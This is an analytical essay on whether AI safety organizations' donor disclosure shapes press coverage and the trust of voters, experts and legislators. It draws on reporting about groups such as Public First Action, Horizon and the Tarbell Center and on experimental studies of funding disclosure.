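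The clearest example is coverage of Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an article in The Intercept on October 29, described the Public First network's funding through donors who were already public. It mentioned Dario Amodei's $1 million and the millions from Anthropic that the network could not use on elections, but not the unnamed donors who had supplied most of Public First Action's money. Withholding those donors' names did not keep the network's funding out of the news. It left readers to judge the network by its few public donors, which made it look closer to Anthropic than it may be.

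Encode's funding drew the most attention in October 2025, when Goldman in Fortune and several other reporters covered OpenAI's subpoenas. Encode's list of donor names could not settle whether Elon Musk paid for its work, because the list may have been incomplete and he could have donated without appearing on it. Publishing the amounts would have helped more. If the named donors had accounted for 95% of Encode's income, undisclosed donors could have supplied at most 5%.

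PauseAI should be the most informative of the three cases, but there seems to be no comparable news story about where its money comes from. Its openness may have left reporters with nothing to uncover, or the group may have been too small to be worth investigating.

Even with a good story about each group, the comparison couldn't show that disclosure caused the difference in coverage. Only one group follows each policy, so the policy's effect can't be separated from the effects of everything else about that group. Public First Action finances election ads, which would attract reporters whatever it published. Encode was in the news because a company had sent it a subpoena. PauseAI holds street protests. Expected coverage could also influence disclosure, since a group that expects hostile coverage has more reason to publish a donor list in advance.

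Reporters also don't depend on a group's own page for funding information. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) discusses Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had investigated a security breach involving OpenAI. The headline version of the story said that Redwood "runs on a $36m grant". The grant came from Coefficient Giving, which publishes most of its grants, so Redwood would have struggled to keep the figure private.

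#### Two changes of policy

Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action comes closest to a before-and-after test of whether disclosure changes press coverage. News organizations assumed the money could pay for campaigning until the company disclosed its restriction on the gift. By October, Sledge was reporting the restriction as fact.

Disclosure almost certainly changed coverage in this case, because reporters could not have known about the restriction otherwise. But it corrected a factual mistake, which is easier than winning trust. The correction also did not reach everyone. In September, Campaign Legal Center still listed Anthropic among donors trying to elect candidates.

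Coefficient Giving, by contrast, began disclosing less. It stopped writing summaries of most grants in mid-2025 and took its new name that November. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that critical stories, particularly a series in Politico, had bothered the organization, and that it had recently hired more staff with experience in political communications. David Sacks, a White House adviser, launched his attack on the movement's donors in the same month as the name change. Because all of this happened within about half a year, nobody could isolate the effect of the thinner grant records.

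### Published grants as material for attacks

Openness can also help critics. On October 13, 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the best-known investigation of AI safety funding. It focused on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows.

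The article reported that three senators working with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a licensing plan for AI companies. It also listed Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The RAND Corporation had received more than $15 million in spring 2023.

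Much of this was already public. Horizon listed on its website where its fellows worked, and Open Philanthropy had explained on its own site that they might help draft legislation. Fortune (2023) still told its readers four days later that the organization was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Information that has been on a website for a year can still seem secret to readers when a reporter puts it together. The same week, Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, introduced several new groups through their links to effective altruism and to donors such as Dustin Moskovitz.

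The investigation also reported what the two organizations would not say, which weakens the case for a funder to publish less. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, declined to give its total spending on Horizon fellows since the first grant, saying the number was still changing. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when asked how much of its current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

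Horizon gained little by withholding the figure. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Foundations' grants are public, so such figures usually become known anyway. Horizon's reluctance to discuss the money also drew a separate story.

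Disclosure would have satisfied only some of the critics quoted in the Politico article. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask where they came from, and he asked for "full disclosure". Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, had an objection that disclosure would not resolve. He thought congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

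RAND's case shows that a group that reports all its income has little control over which donor reporters and critics focus on. Politico focused on RAND's money from Open Philanthropy. Three years later, *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), an attack on the field by the anti-censorship group Foundation for Freedom Online, stressed that RAND gets more than half of its funding from the federal government.

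#### Weiss-Blatt's funding maps

Sacks used Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research in his attack, which shows how database records can end up being used in politics. Weiss-Blatt published another funding map in October 2026.

A map of this kind is biased because it can show only disclosed money. Public databases list individual grants from Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn, while Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures, both large funders, publish far less. The most open donors therefore look even more dominant than they are, and those that publish least go unnoticed. This penalizes openness, although funding is in fact concentrated.

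#### The critics' own backers

Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, argues that people who attack safety groups over their funding should face the same questions. He collected more than 10,000 posts on X for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". He found that all nine spiked after September 8, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread that drew more than 173 million views.

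Many of the most vocal accounts had links to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for it, including Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz. Johnston accepts that well-funded safety groups deserve skepticism, but he complains that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

His evidence supports that claim better than it supports the idea of a coordinated campaign. He found the accounts by searching for people promoting the narrative, so his sample can't show what share of all criticism comes from the industry. He also found that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily. And he runs a group that the movement's critics might well target.

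The attacks he documents surged after a resignation made AI risk front-page news, not after any group published or withheld a donor list. METR was one of the targets, even though it names supporters and has strict donor rules. If attacks depend mainly on how prominent the movement is, a group's disclosure policy may affect what its critics can say but have little effect on whether they attack.

### Who pays for reporting on AI

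Some donors to AI safety groups also fund journalism about AI, mainly through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places early-career reporters in newsrooms and pays for individual projects. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database built from public sources, records $25,993,457 in grants to the center between 2022 and 2026.

| Funder | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
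| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | Under 1% |
| Seven others | $39,193 | Under 1% |

The center now plans to spend $10 million on journalism by the end of 2027, as Tani (2026) first reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. The first grants are $480,000 for an NPR video podcast about AI and $250,000 for an NPR desk that covers power and influence. The center discloses donors who give more than $10,000 and asks the newsrooms it supports to disclose its help, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*.

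Newsrooms have not always done so without prompting. In 2025, NBC News published a story about OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits, written by a reporter whom Tarbell was paying. OpenAI complained privately that the Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the story, funded Tarbell, and NBC then added a disclosure. As far as Tani could establish, OpenAI did not dispute the reporting. But NBC could have prevented a fair complaint about an otherwise sound article by including one sentence of disclosure at publication.

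The complaint also singled out the institute, which supplied less than 1% of Tarbell's recorded grants, while Coefficient Giving supplied nearly 90%. A disclosure that names only the donor directly linked to the story can leave readers with a poor idea of who funds the program as a whole.

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, says the organization never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People at three of the host news organizations told Tani that their editors supervise the fellows. These statements answer the charge that donors dictate stories, but not the weaker charge that a program can influence coverage by choosing who becomes a reporter. One of Tarbell's calls for applications described the ideal candidate as someone concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI.

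The center's money has reached several outlets that have investigated donor disclosure. Transformer, which criticized Public First Action for concealing its donors, is Tarbell's own publication. The Verge, where Field reported on the subpoenas, has hosted several Tarbell fellows. Semafor, which broke the story about Tarbell's links to newsrooms, briefly hosted one but ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

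Gage (2026) reported in *The AI Factions* that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by November 6, of which $44.4 million came from groups that favor safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds. Her figures are from Transformer's tracker, which draws on public FEC records, so readers can check them.

Transformer's record doesn't fit the simplest theory of donor control. It pressed a group on its donors' side of the debate to reveal its funding, and in October Hashim and Irwin described AI safety PACs as "a major funding force", though such groups might prefer to be seen as underdogs. Still, readers who know who funds Transformer can ask which stories it has not pursued, and they can't find out from its published coverage.

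AI companies also fund journalism. In September 2026, OpenAI committed another $10 million, half in cash and half in credit for its products, to a fellowship program run by the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*).

### Experiments with voters

Political scientists have tested donor disclosure most thoroughly with election ads. For *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky ran an online experiment in which people watched an attack ad from an outside group. Some also received information about the group's donors, in formats modeled on proposed disclosure rules. Those participants supported the attacked candidate more than people who saw only the ad did, because knowing about the financial interests behind the message led them to discount it.

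The same researchers later ran three experiments that varied only the sponsor of an attack ad (*Attacks without Consequence?*, 2015). Candidates suffered less backlash when a party made the attack for them, and least when an outside group did, probably because many viewers did not connect the candidate with the group's ad.

In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler (2015) compared attack ads by a candidate with attack ads by an unfamiliar group, and told some participants who the group's donors were. The group's ads were more effective than the candidate's when participants weren't told about the donors, but only about as effective when they were.

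These results are discouraging for an advocacy group. In the experiments, disclosure counts as a success when it makes an audience more skeptical, which is good for voters but reduces the group's influence. A super PAC that runs ads supporting AI safeguards might persuade fewer people if the ads named executives at an AI company as its main donors.

Abby Wood's *Voters Use Campaign Finance Transparency and Compliance Information* (2023) gives a group more reason to disclose its donors. Wood described hypothetical candidates to survey participants and varied how transparent their campaign funding was. Participants favored candidates with more transparent funding and viewed those helped by undisclosed money less favorably.

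The findings are compatible because the participants learned different things. People who watch an ad from an unfamiliar group seldom think about its donors, so naming them can only raise doubts. Wood's participants knew that the money was undisclosed, and they held it against the candidate. Whether secrecy helps a group may therefore depend on whether anyone draws attention to it. Public First Action faces well-funded opponents and reporters who ask about its donors, so it can't count on voters not noticing its secrecy.

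None of these studies involved AI groups, and most were about candidates. They measured reactions to a single ad or a short description, usually within minutes. They can't show how a reader who already has a view of the AI safety movement would react to a donor page.

### Experiments with experts and officials

Unlike voters, legislators and their staff deal with the same groups repeatedly, have to judge technical claims and can ask about funding directly. The closest large experiment on how professionals respond to disclosed funding comes from medicine.

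Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent invented summaries of drug trials to 503 American doctors, of whom 269 responded. The trials varied in rigor, and each summary named either no funder, a drug company or the US government's National Institutes of Health.

Naming a drug company multiplied the odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe the drug by 0.68, compared with naming no funder. If half of them would otherwise have been willing, that corresponds to a fall to about 40%:

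0.68 ÷ (1 + 0.68) ≈ 0.40

Company funding also lowered doctors' confidence in the results (odds ratio 0.71). Doctors discounted rigorous trials as well as weak ones, although a rigorous trial gives a company less room to distort the result. Similarly, a staffer might trust a careful AI policy report less after reading that an Anthropic investor had paid for it. A group with such a funder has a legitimate reason to fear disclosure, because it could lose credibility that its work deserves.

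Disclosure may also change how the person making it behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

| Advisers' incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
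| Paid for accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| Paid for high guesses, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Advisers exaggerated more once they had disclosed their incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning or expected the students to discount their advice. The students did discount it, but not enough. An advocacy group, unlike a student adviser, has a lasting reputation to protect. Still, the result gives groups a reason not to treat a donor page as permission to exaggerate, and not to assume that readers will fully correct for what they learn from it.

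Research on government staff has mostly examined who produced advice, not who paid for it. In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, Carey Doberstein (2017) gave research summaries to policy staff in British Columbia's government and randomly varied the named source. The staff found the same content much more credible when it was attributed to academics than to think tanks or advocacy groups. A donor list might reduce that gap, but the study did not test this.

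*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organization told some offices that the attendees were donors and the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the attendees were donors.

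This is good evidence that offices respond to information about money, but it concerns political donors, whom an office has a reason to please. It doesn't show whether staff would trust an advocacy group less after learning that a billionaire paid its salaries. Staff might even take the group more seriously as a political force.

### What legislators have said

Researchers do not appear to have published any surveys, interviews or experiments on how AI safety groups' funding affects the trust of legislators or their staff. The public record consists mainly of statements by a few offices, and most of these statements defend an arrangement that a reporter had questioned.

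The best examples are congressional offices' replies to Politico in 2023 about their Horizon fellows. A spokesperson for Senator Blumenthal said the senator made his own policy decisions, but would not say whether the fellow was working on his licensing plan. Senator Martin Heinrich's office stressed that senior aides supervised its fellow, and the House Science Committee gave a similar answer. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and Senator Mike Rounds's office did not respond. The Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its former fellow full-time.

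None of these offices said in the article that it would let its fellow go or ask for more information about who was paying. That suggests the funding did not alarm them much, but an office with doubts would be unlikely to share them with a reporter asking about its own staff. The offices also replied before publication, so their replies can't show how they reacted to the story.

After a September 2023 hearing on AI risks, Senator Mitt Romney commented on the substance of the testimony, saying that what he heard from RAND's Jeff Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND had received its grants from Open Philanthropy a few months earlier. There is no record of whether Romney knew about the grants or would have cared. Even the House's witness form would not have shown them, because it does not cover private donors.

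Other legislators have been more skeptical. In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They questioned the quality of work in the field and the lack of an open process for choosing recipients. Their letter came two months after the Politico investigation, but it concerned public spending, not private donors. Senator Ted Cruz's 2024 letter about GovAI was more relevant to disclosure, although a donor list would not have answered his question about foreign registration.

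An advocacy group could run its own test by requesting meetings with congressional offices, attaching a one-page summary of its donors to a random half of the requests, and comparing how many offices in each half agreed. If 30% of offices normally said yes and the group wrote to all 535 voting members of Congress, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 11 percentage points or more. With 200 offices, the difference would have to be about 18 points. The test would probably miss a smaller effect, which could still matter a great deal to a group that needs a handful of votes.
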